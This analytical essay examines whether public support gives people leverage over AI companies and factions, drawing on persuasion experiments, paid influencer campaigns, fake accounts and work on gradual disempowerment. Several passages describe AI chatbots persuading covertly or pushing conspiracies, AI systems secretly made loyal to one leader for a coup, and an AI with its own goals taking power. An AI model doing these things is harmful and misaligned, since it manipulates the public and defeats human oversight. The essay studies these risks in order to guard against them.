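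A law that restricted what companies could release, passed despite their objections, would be much better evidence of popular leverage. Congress may attempt one in 2027, but even that might not be conclusive. Anthropic already says it wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, so a powerful company would again be on the public's side.

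## Can money and AI create the public support that rivals want?

If factions can win public support with advertising or a persuasive chatbot, they don't have to make concessions for it. This objection to the rivalry argument succeeds only if factions give up less by persuading people than by making concessions, and if the persuasion lasts until the support is useful. The persuasion also has to work while rivals are trying to persuade the same people of the opposite.

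### How little ordinary campaigning does

Experiments on American elections suggest that campaigns change very few votes. Typically, a campaign randomly chooses which voters to visit, call or send mail, and researchers later compare whom the contacted and uncontacted voters support. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments and added nine of their own, run with a national canvassing organization. In general elections, the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets. Their best guess for television and online ads was also zero, though they had less evidence on advertising.

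Campaigns that contacted voters many months before an election often changed minds, but the effect faded before election day. By then, Kalla and Broockman argue, voters have heard the arguments they care to remember, and most know which party they prefer. Opposing campaigns canceling each other out doesn't explain the zero effect near election day, because an opponent can't tell which voters the experiment picked and so can't respond only to them.

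Persuasion may be easier on AI policy. The same research found real effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. The AI super PACs had their clearest successes in primaries, and residents decided on data centers through ballot measures. Persuasion also worked in some general elections, when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked hard to find voters who would object. That exception should help the AI industry's critics more than the industry.

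Advertising experiments give less reason to think money can buy support. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 presidential ads from 2016 in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, some members of a national sample watched one or two campaign ads and others watched a car insurance commercial, then all of them answered questions about the candidates. The average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved people's intended vote by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

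The ads had about the same effect whether they attacked or praised a candidate, and whether the viewer was a Democrat or a Republican. They were no more effective in the primaries, which seems to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's finding. But voters knew far more about the 2016 presidential candidates than about most of the congressional candidates AI committees supported. The experiments also made sure that people watched the ads, which a campaign cannot do.

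A rich faction can improve its chances of persuading people by testing many ads and broadcasting only the best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* examines 146 experiments in which 51 campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people, and reports small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the ads were. But the best of many weak ads is probably still fairly weak.

### AI against champion debaters

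Unlike an ad, a conversation lets a persuader answer the objections a particular person raises. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with an OpenAI model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message written by the same model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. The table shows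 the average change in rating compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Who did the persuading | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI won mostly by saying more. It sent almost 300 words at a time with no delay, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how much people changed their views, and participants could barely tell which claims were false. A faction with a weak case could therefore persuade people by making many claims.

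*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also found that the truth had no reliable advantage. AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them, and substantially shifted their beliefs in both directions. The models became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to give only accurate information.

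These effects extend beyond survey answers to behavior. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behavior.

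But most of the effect doesn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues returned to their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use persuasion instead of making concessions. A faction that persuades people in the spring will have lost most of the benefit by November, and if it waits until the last few weeks of a general election, it will be trying to move votes when they are hard to move.

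### Getting people to listen

The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had signed up for it, and their policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would give a political campaign that much attention for free. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps: a person must receive a message and then accept it. AI is very good at getting people to accept a message, but that does little to get them to receive it.

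An AI company might try to get around this by slipping its arguments into conversations people are already having. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

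Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The most likely explanation is that people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot, so it had few chances to make the hidden arguments. Hidden persuasion might work better on a subject people raise every day. A chatbot could also raise the subject itself, but users would notice if it kept steering them toward tax policy.

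A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If a conversation moved every one of them 21 points in the same direction, overall public opinion would shift by about 1.7 points. If that shift faded as fast as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about a quarter of a point would remain several months later. Even this overstates the likely effect, because most people who ask chatbots about politics want simple facts.

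People also resist when they know someone is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot became less persuasive when people learned its instructions beforehand, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief warning also reduced persuasion. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reported that people in the United States and Britain rated political outreach as less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when its purpose was to persuade them. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling a message as written by AI has not made it less persuasive, so people seem to object more to the intent to persuade than to the use of AI.

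Rivals can also answer each other. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, later corrections reversed the effect of conversations that promoted conspiracy theories. Rivalry should therefore limit how far any one faction can shape opinion, but only on questions where the factions disagree and the other side's answer reaches the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap AI persuasion might also help small groups that can't afford canvassers.

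By the midterms, campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence that AI's superhuman results in experiments have led to persuasion in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve. They are probably right so far, although a shift of one or two points in a House race would be very hard to detect.

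### Paid voices and hidden sponsors

The groups fighting over AI policy have mostly relied on older methods. Koltai examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for or against candidates, including ads from both big super PAC networks. Like Leading the Future, Public First told different voters different things. In Texas, its Republican arm ran an ad for Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm ran one for Colin Allred. Each ad was tailored to that party's view of Trump, and neither mentioned AI.

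Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, tried to change what people think about AI. It paid social media influencers to promote American AI and to warn that China's progress could threaten Americans' jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which summarizes a WIRED investigation.

Other campaigns were harder to trace. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid for over a year to share articles that mostly favored the AI industry. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the industry. The evidence is that the influencers' links passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people for the clicks they bring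 in. Few of the posts disclosed payment, and one that did named Build American AI.

The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend was counting clicks, but they don't show who hired it, and the firm declined to comment. Its campaigns did not all serve one client's interests. Several promoted Nvidia's chip sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with Build American AI's warnings about Chinese AI. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", although OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

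In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received a request for comment from a reporter named Michael Chen. He passed it on to Model Republic, which could find no such journalist. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Model Republic concluded that Chen was a bot working for an AI-generated news site whose articles attacked the AI industry's critics. It also found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the super PAC Leading the Future. Model Republic wrote in its headline that the super PAC "appears to be" paying for the site. The evidence supports no stronger claim, since a consulting firm can have other clients.

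The experiments on disclosure suggest why a sponsor might want to stay hidden. If people discount an argument once they know someone is trying to persuade them, a post that looks like an influencer's own opinion is more persuasive than one marked as an ad. Velez and colleagues tested a different kind of concealment, in which people weren't told that a chatbot was trying to persuade them. The influencers argued openly but hid who was paying them.

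Safety groups also spend money to get attention. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been amplifying online attacks that describe warnings about AI as a paid influence campaign. Johnston, who writes for Model Republic, concedes that many well-funded groups are working hard to warn the public about AI risk. Some of this funding is disclosed, such as Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, but people who see the nonprofit's issue ads cannot find out who else paid for them. Critics of the industry did most of the investigating described here, so the findings are not good grounds for concluding that the industry hides more than its opponents do.

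None of this visibly improved the public's opinion of AI. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast held fairly steady through September 2026. That share might have risen without the paid posts, but even then the posts would have mostly prevented a loss of support rather than created new support.

A hidden campaign can succeed without changing any voter's mind, however, if it changes what politicians believe about voters. AI can now easily produce the flood of letters that Kollman considered good evidence of salience. If officials can't tell real anger from fake anger, a faction could fake public support. Officials who know this might also start ignoring real letters, and then people with a real complaint would need to show it in a way that takes more effort, such as turning up at a council meeting or collecting signatures for a ballot measure.

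### Foreign campaigns and foreign accusations

In November 2026, hundreds of fake accounts defended Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after news reports that US intelligence believed he had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* reports that the accounts had also attacked limits on chip exports in thousands of posts, and traces them to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. That claim makes it sound like a commercial operation. Its origin is not evidence that Israel's government was involved, nor does the help its posts gave Nvidia show that the company ordered them.

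China's government has joined the argument openly. In June, People's Daily Online used WIRED's story about the paid influencers in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) to argue that Americans were exaggerating a Chinese AI threat. The article is state propaganda, but it ran under a state newspaper's name, so readers could judge the source. Build American AI had in effect supplied the material for the article by keeping its own campaign quiet.

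At least one public claim that China is secretly behind opposition to a data center was made without evidence. In the spring of 2026, hundreds of people protested in Box Elder County, Utah, against the approval of the Stratos Project, a planned 40,000-acre data center. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later said he had "no evidence" for this and now faces a defamation suit (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*). Richards argues that such accusations are becoming a common tactic because dissent is easier to dismiss once people connect it with a foreign power.

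China may still have tried to influence the debate, despite O'Leary's retraction. It competes with the United States in AI and would have a motive to encourage anything that slows American construction. But to show that it did, an investigator would need to trace money or accounts to the Chinese state, as Model Republic tried to do with the tracking links. Even then, a foreign campaign would poorly explain 80% majorities in small Ohio towns, where residents had complaints about secrecy and farmland that anyone could check.

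### Who controls the chatbots

If every faction can rent equally persuasive AI, the companies that build it may gain the most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer can tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Developers' choices already have this effect in small ways. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether an OpenAI model would argue for 60 British policy positions. The model refused only one, a flat tax that might cost poorer people more, and did so in five of ten attempts. OpenAI probably meant to keep the model out of political campaigning, not to protect progressive taxation. But someone campaigning for a flat tax would still have received less help than someone campaigning for any of the other 59 positions.

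Some companies' models also persuade better than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign ads. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the least. If Anthropic refused to let campaigns use Claude for persuasion, they would have to use something less persuasive.

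Owners and governments have already tried to influence what AI models say. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes how the Trump White House used executive orders and the government's buying power to push AI companies away from what it considers "woke" values, and how Musk has shaped Grok to reflect his own ideology.

It doesn't follow that chatbots favor their makers' positions on AI law. Someone could test this by asking models from several companies about the FRONTIER Act, with many different wordings, and checking whether each model leans toward its own maker's view. The results could be hard to interpret. If Claude favored mandatory testing, that might be because of Anthropic's influence, or because most Americans favor keeping AI under control and much of the text Claude learned from presumably reflects that view.

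For now, AI companies have fairly limited opportunities to influence political opinion through chatbots. Bode and Groome report that between 5% and 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political, and that people asked for facts much more often than for judgments such as whom to vote for. A chatbot has little opportunity to promote its maker's views when someone asks when the polls close, but if asked what an AI bill would do, it could leave out a provision inconvenient to its maker without saying anything false.

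Competition between developers offers some protection against this. A user who suspects that ChatGPT is slanting its account of a bill can ask Claude or Gemini, and each company would be glad to expose a rival's bias. The protection is weaker on questions where the companies agree, such as whether the country needs more data centers, and it would disappear if one company or government controlled most of the chatbots people use.

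## Would public support still give people leverage if their work were not needed?

In 2026, people pressure AI companies and officials through elections, building permits, purchases, jobs, lawsuits and share prices. Full automation would end the pressure that comes from jobs. The other forms of pressure don't require people to work, but each depends on something that automation could weaken.

### What each channel depends on

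| Channel | Example from 2026 | What it depends on | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Piqua, Ohio, recalled three officials over a data center | Losers obey the result | Could survive |
| Local permits | DeForest, Wisconsin, turned down a $12 billion project | The law gives residents a say, and developers need their land | Could survive |
| Customers' money | ChatGPT users deleted the app | People have income that companies want | Survives only if people have income without wages |
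| Employees' refusal | OpenAI staff objected to Greg Brockman's political donations | The company needs its staff | Disappears |
| Courts | A judge suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic | Judges are independent, and the government obeys them | Could survive, mainly for those who can afford to sue |
| Investors | Shares in several AI companies fell after the election | Owning capital | Survives, mainly for the rich |

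If people lost their wages, they would also lose most of their influence as customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that about 60% of the economy's output goes to pay for labor. Without wages, most households could spend only what they earned from property or received from the government. If they lived on government payments, the government would decide how much money they could withhold in a boycott.

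Investors would keep their influence, but few ordinary people would share it. According to Gardels, the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all equities.

Nobody needs a job to vote, but votes and permits still depend on the labor of the people who carry out the result. An election matters only if the losers give up power, and a ban on data centers matters only if someone will stop the construction. If a president ignored an election result today, officials, police officers and soldiers would have to decide whether to go along, and enough of them might refuse. Machines that did their jobs would remove this obstacle, unless someone had designed the machines to refuse too.

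Fear of rivals is another reason to obey an election. A losing faction may accept the result because it expects to win next time, or because the other factions would unite against it if it refused. Neither motive depends on anybody's labor, and the rivalry argument relies heavily on them.

In the American South after the Civil War, neither economic need nor party rivalry was enough to protect Black people's right to vote once the people in power stopped respecting it. The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1870, prohibited states from denying people the vote because of their race. *How Suffrage Politics Made—and Makes—America* (2018) describes how Southern Democrats pushed Black voters and politicians out of competitive politics, which effectively nullified the amendment by about 1900. The South depended on Black workers throughout this period, and Republicans had strong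 reason to want Black Southerners' votes.

### Putting a price on public support

A simple model can illustrate how much rival factions might give up for public support. Let V be what a faction gains if a decision goes its way, and let d be how much public backing raises its chance of winning. The backing is worth V × d to the faction, so it will give up at most that much to get it. If V is $10 billion and d is 2 percentage points, the limit is $200 million.

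That limits what the faction gives up, but people may gain more or less than the limit suggests. Split among about 340 million Americans, $200 million in cash is about 60 cents each. But a safety rule that cost a company $200 million could be worth far more to the public if it prevented a disaster. People also gain more each when fewer of them share the money. If a town of 10,000 people made the decision, the limit would be $20,000 per resident, which helps explain why a developer made DeForest an unusually generous offer.

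Competition pushes the payment toward the limit. If one faction offers concessions that cost it $50 million, a rival with as much at stake can offer $60 million, and the two can keep outbidding each other until the offers reach $200 million.

However, if both sides court the public equally well, their efforts cancel out, and each has promised something for no advantage. Both would do better to agree not to compete, which would leave the public with close to nothing. For example, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) reports that Britain's Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, colluded between 1859 and 1865 to keep the issue of extending the vote out of Parliament. Such agreements get harder to maintain as the number of factions grows, because each faction can gain by breaking the agreement.

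Cheap persuasion also reduces the concessions a faction would make to win support. If it could gain the same 2 points from a $30 million advertising campaign, it would not give up more than $30 million in concessions. For now, the effects of persuasion mostly fade within months, which raises the total cost. A faction that had to run the campaign seven times would spend $210 million and would do better to make the concession.

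Force can make public support worth even less. If force settles nine out of ten such disputes and public backing matters only in the tenth, the limit drops to $20 million. If force settles all of them, there is no reason to pay the public anything.

Full automation could also make V enormous. If control of an automated economy were worth $10 trillion to a faction, raising its chance of winning control by 2 percentage points would be worth $200 billion. This is the most hopeful result in the model, but higher stakes also make the alternatives to public support more tempting. Nobody sensible would attempt a coup over a $10 billion decision, because they would lose everything if it failed, but somebody might for $10 trillion, especially if machines did the fighting.

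Some people's support would also be worth more than others'. A faction gains little by courting people who will support it anyway or who never will, so even fierce rivalry would do little for people whom no faction thought it could win over. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI to threaten Democratic voters' jobs more than Republican voters', because it affects young office workers in cities first. Leicht concludes that Republicans will feel less pressure to respond.

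The model also assumes that factions keep their promises. But once a faction no longer needs the public's backing, it has no reason to keep its promises unless it expects to need that backing again. This problem is central to the best-known economic explanation of why elites extended the vote.

### Did elites share the vote out of fear or rivalry?

In the nineteenth century, the small elites that controlled most Western governments extended the vote to poorer men. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that they did so because they feared revolution. In their model, the poor only occasionally have a real chance of a successful revolt. When that chance comes, the rich can offer to tax themselves and share the money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. If a revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, the poor can count on payments in only about one year out of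 ten. If that is too little to prevent a revolt, the elite gives the poor the vote, which lets them set taxes every year.

Oddly, this implies that people who can often threaten revolt may get money instead of the vote, because the constant threat keeps the payments coming. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state long before it became a full democracy.

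In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if people could not strike and machines could defeat any revolt, the elite would keep the vote to itself and share nothing. People who already had the vote would be safe, but only because the model assumes that nobody can take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this assumption by saying that once political parties have formed, it is relatively hard for any group to shut out the rest. Automation might make it much easier to do so.

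*Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) offers an explanation for why elites would extend the vote even without any threat from the people who lack it. When few people can vote, politicians win elections by doing favors for the voters they might persuade. Suppose a politician has £1,000 to spend and a tenth of the voters are persuadable. With 100 voters, each of the ten persuadable voters can get £100 in favors. With 10,000 voters, each of the thousand can get only £1, so spending the money on a sewer worth £5 to every resident wins more votes. Most of the original voters never received any favors, so they gain if a larger electorate makes politicians build sewers instead.

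British cities badly needed sewers. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. As the electorate grew, local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the new money went to sewers, clean water and paved roads. Welfare spending fell as a share of the economy over most of the century, which is hard to explain if the elite was buying off revolutionaries.

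In Lizzeri and Persico's account, factions of the elite compete with each other, but none seeks the support of the poor. The poor benefit because they need the same sewers as people who already vote. People who can neither strike nor fight could still benefit this way, but they would get only what the elite also wanted for itself. A rich owner whose machines provided clean water and medical care at home would have less reason to pay for everyone else's.

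In a stronger kind of rivalry, parties extend the vote to win new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this explains Britain's reform of 1867. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives had just helped defeat a Liberal plan to let more men vote, and then passed an even broader one. But it was a poor way to win votes, because it increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think Disraeli was limiting the damage from a reform that popular pressure had made inevitable.

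Other research also suggests that fear of revolution was the main reason for extending the vote to poorer men. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutionary events in neighboring countries to measure how threatened each European elite felt between 1820 and 1938. This is a good measure because a revolution next door can frighten a government without being caused by its own reforms. They found strong support for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. Lizzeri and Persico regard their own account as complementary to that theory, and the two partly explain different periods. Britain's big increase in taxes came after 1867, when working-class men began to get the vote.

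The history of women's suffrage fits the rivalry argument much better. Adam Przeworski's worldwide study, *Conquered or Granted?*, concludes that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, but to women because of electoral considerations. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, explains how this worked in the most common case, where women gained the vote after some men already had it. Politicians in close contests supported reform when they expected women to vote for their party. Suffrage movements mattered because they showed politicians what women wanted and could help bring women to the polls. In Québec, the Liberal Party turned to women's suffrage in 1939, when it was vulnerable and hoped to win with women's votes.

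But rivalry was a slow and selective way for women to win the vote. Conservative parties that had to accept reform often insisted on including only the women they considered safe. Norway first gave the vote to women who owned property, and Britain to older, wealthier women. Swiss women did not get the vote until 1971, 123 years after Swiss men.

Those in power may also have given up fairly little by granting women the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that women's suffrage had no major effect on redistribution from rich to poor, so the rich had less reason to resist it. Braun and Kvasnicka, in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, found that the scarcity of women in the American West helped them gain the vote there. Scarcity might have given women more bargaining power, or men might have risked less by letting such a small group vote.

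This is still the best precedent for the rivalry argument, because parties gave women a lasting right even though women posed no serious threat of revolution. But women did much of the work that families and economies needed, and the parties were competing in elections whose results they already accepted. Neither condition would be certain under full automation.

### The case that people would lose their influence

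*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes the explicit influence people have when they vote or choose what to buy from the implicit influence they have because governments and companies cannot function without them. The paper argues that implicit influence may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If people's work were no longer needed, elections could continue but matter less and less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose little by ignoring its citizens, and automated police could stop protests before they grew.

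This can happen without a conspiracy, because companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to faster ones that don't, and governments fear that they will fall behind other countries in the same way. This is a serious problem for the rivalry argument. Rivalry is supposed to make factions court the public, but it also pushes them to automate the jobs that give the public its influence.

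Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare an automated economy to a country that depends on oil revenue. They think powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people make them money and because people affect their hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason, since a government that can sell oil has less need for educated, productive taxpayers. Automation would weaken this reason much further. The rivalry argument depends on people's effect on power being enough, on its own, to make these organizations care about them.

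Oil states suggest that public support sometimes gives people leverage even when their work is not needed. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had similar resource income per person and autocrats who ruled for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to credible threats of revolt in Oman, which led its rulers to build a welfare state.

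Drago and Laine doubt that public support would give people much leverage over rulers with advanced AI. Rulers who make concessions out of fear can withdraw them later, and surveillance and cheap drones would give them less to fear. Armed drones could concentrate power as bronze weapons once did if only a few people controlled them. Bronze was scarce, so small elites in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was cheap enough to arm large armies of ordinary men, and *The Intelligence Curse* reports that power then spread more widely and inequality fell.

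*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how one small group might end the rivalry. The group would use AI in place of the soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate, so it would not need to win anyone's support. The danger would be greatest if AI systems were loyal to one leader, if someone had secretly built such loyalty into them, or if only a few people had access to the most powerful ones.

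### Replies to the pessimists

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* shows society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that it includes many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the decline, even though people notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organize. Jedlička expects the anticipation of extremely advanced AI alone to cause major upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

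The data center votes support Jedlička's view, because people organized against something they disliked and often stopped it. *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would coordinate to resist, but argues that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. So far, companies have had little visible success with public opinion. But people who resist today can still vote, strike, spend and refuse orders. Jedlička's objection is therefore much stronger before full automation than after it, when people might be just as angry but have fewer ways to stop anything.

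*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes critical of the paper, still praises its argument about culture. According to that argument, a society's beliefs and habits have until now had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, or the society failed. Automation would remove that limit, so a faction could spread ideas that made people passive or miserable without hurting its own economy.

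A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* disputes its use of oil states. Norway is rich and democratic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo is neither, but the two countries differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what good institutions achieved. The criticism is fair, and larger samples help mostly with measuring economic growth, not whether governments listen to their people. Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* describes a sample of 113 countries in which an average country with fuels and minerals as half its exports grew about 0.9% a year more slowly than one without them. Oil states also still need some workers, and Norway gets only about 30% of its government revenue from oil, so no country has yet shown what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

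A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, since they couldn't easily use people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. This gives ambitious leaders a selfish reason to keep people in their armies and police forces, and those people could still refuse orders. The risk would not deter a leader who was confident, rightly or wrongly, that the AI was loyal.

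### Making today's leverage last

The best reason for optimism is that people still have all this leverage and could exchange it for something more durable. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, poorer men in the nineteenth century did this when they used their occasional ability to threaten the elite to win the vote, which they could then use every few years without threatening anyone. The lesson for today is to ask for lasting rights and property instead of payments that somebody can stop.

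Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large influx of wealth that doesn't come from people's work, at least when the institutions are there first. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and little corruption, when it discovered oil. Its national fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Established democracies may therefore have a better chance than the gloomiest comparisons suggest, if they act before the new wealth arrives.

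#### Law

A law is most likely to last when somebody powerful would lose by breaking it. In 2025, state officials helped defeat the federal ban on state AI laws because it would have taken away some of their powers, so the public did not have to organize the defense of those laws alone.

This probably matters most for control of automated weapons. A law could require military and police AI to refuse illegal orders, and give courts, legislators and the opposition party ways to check that it does. This would replace some of the protection people now get from soldiers who might refuse to fire. Davidson and colleagues recommend similar measures, including rules against AI systems helping with coups and wider access to powerful systems. Rival factions have good reason to agree to these measures, because none can be sure who will control the government in ten years. They will have much less reason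 once one of them is clearly winning.

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. It argues that such limits would mostly be stopgaps. Because they sacrifice some of the wealth that AI could create, companies will try to get around them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind those that don't. International agreements would help, but governments would have to give up an advantage over each other.

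#### Ownership

People who own part of the automated economy have income without wages, and may also have a say in how companies behave. The proposals from 2026 offer different amounts of each. As Gardels describes it, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take half of the leading AI companies' stock would give the federal government voting shares and equal representation on their boards, so it could block decisions that harmed the public. Sam Altman's 2.5% tax, payable in shares, would at first give the public a much smaller stake and therefore much less control, though the stake would grow if companies paid the tax every year. Senator Ted Cruz supports the idea of a public wealth fund but opposes direct government ownership of AI companies, and wants any individual accounts to hold index or mutual funds. Governor Gavin Newsom of California wants individuals and families to own the shares.

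Government ownership has a serious weakness. If people depend on the state for their income, the state gains leverage over them and becomes harder for them to influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this a shifted burden, because the economy then serves people only if the government continues to. Sanders's plan would give the public real power over AI companies, but only as long as voters controlled the government that held the shares.

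Individual accounts avoid some of this danger. If a retired teacher owns the same index fund as a billionaire, a government that seizes the teacher's shares also gives the billionaire a reason to worry about their own. When rich people act to protect themselves, they also give the teacher some protection. But elites don't always extend their protections to everyone else. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) points out that for much of history only economic elites had secure property rights.

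The rights of owners who contribute nothing may also erode. David Duvenaud, who cowrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that people who formally owned a vast machine economy but produced nothing and made no decisions might end up like kings who became figureheads. He also thinks they might keep their property, since keeping people alive would be very cheap. Shares can also lose value in more ordinary ways. English landowners began the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost influence to entrepreneurs because the new wealth came from factories. An account would have to keep acquiring shares in new companies to avoid a similar decline.

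The existing programs are much too small to replace wages. California deposits up to $1,500 in savings accounts for low-income first graders, and a federal program backed by President Trump deposits $1,000 for young children. If $1,000 grew by 7% a year, it would reach about $3,400 after 18 years. The programs are useful mainly because a later government could put far more money into the accounts without creating a new system.

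#### Using it in time

Lazar and Pascal argue that the public may lose its chance to shape the plans of companies trying to build human-level AI if it doesn't do so now. Jedlička's social singularity offers some hope, since people may react to full automation before it happens, while they can still strike and refuse orders. But voters would have to care about who will control the technology later, and in 2026 they mostly used their power to keep data centers out of their towns.

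Towns willing to accept a data center could use the same power to seek a permanent share of its revenue, secured by contract, instead of a new park or a promise of jobs. They would have the most bargaining power before construction began. But each town would have to bargain separately, and a company could still choose a place that asked for nothing.
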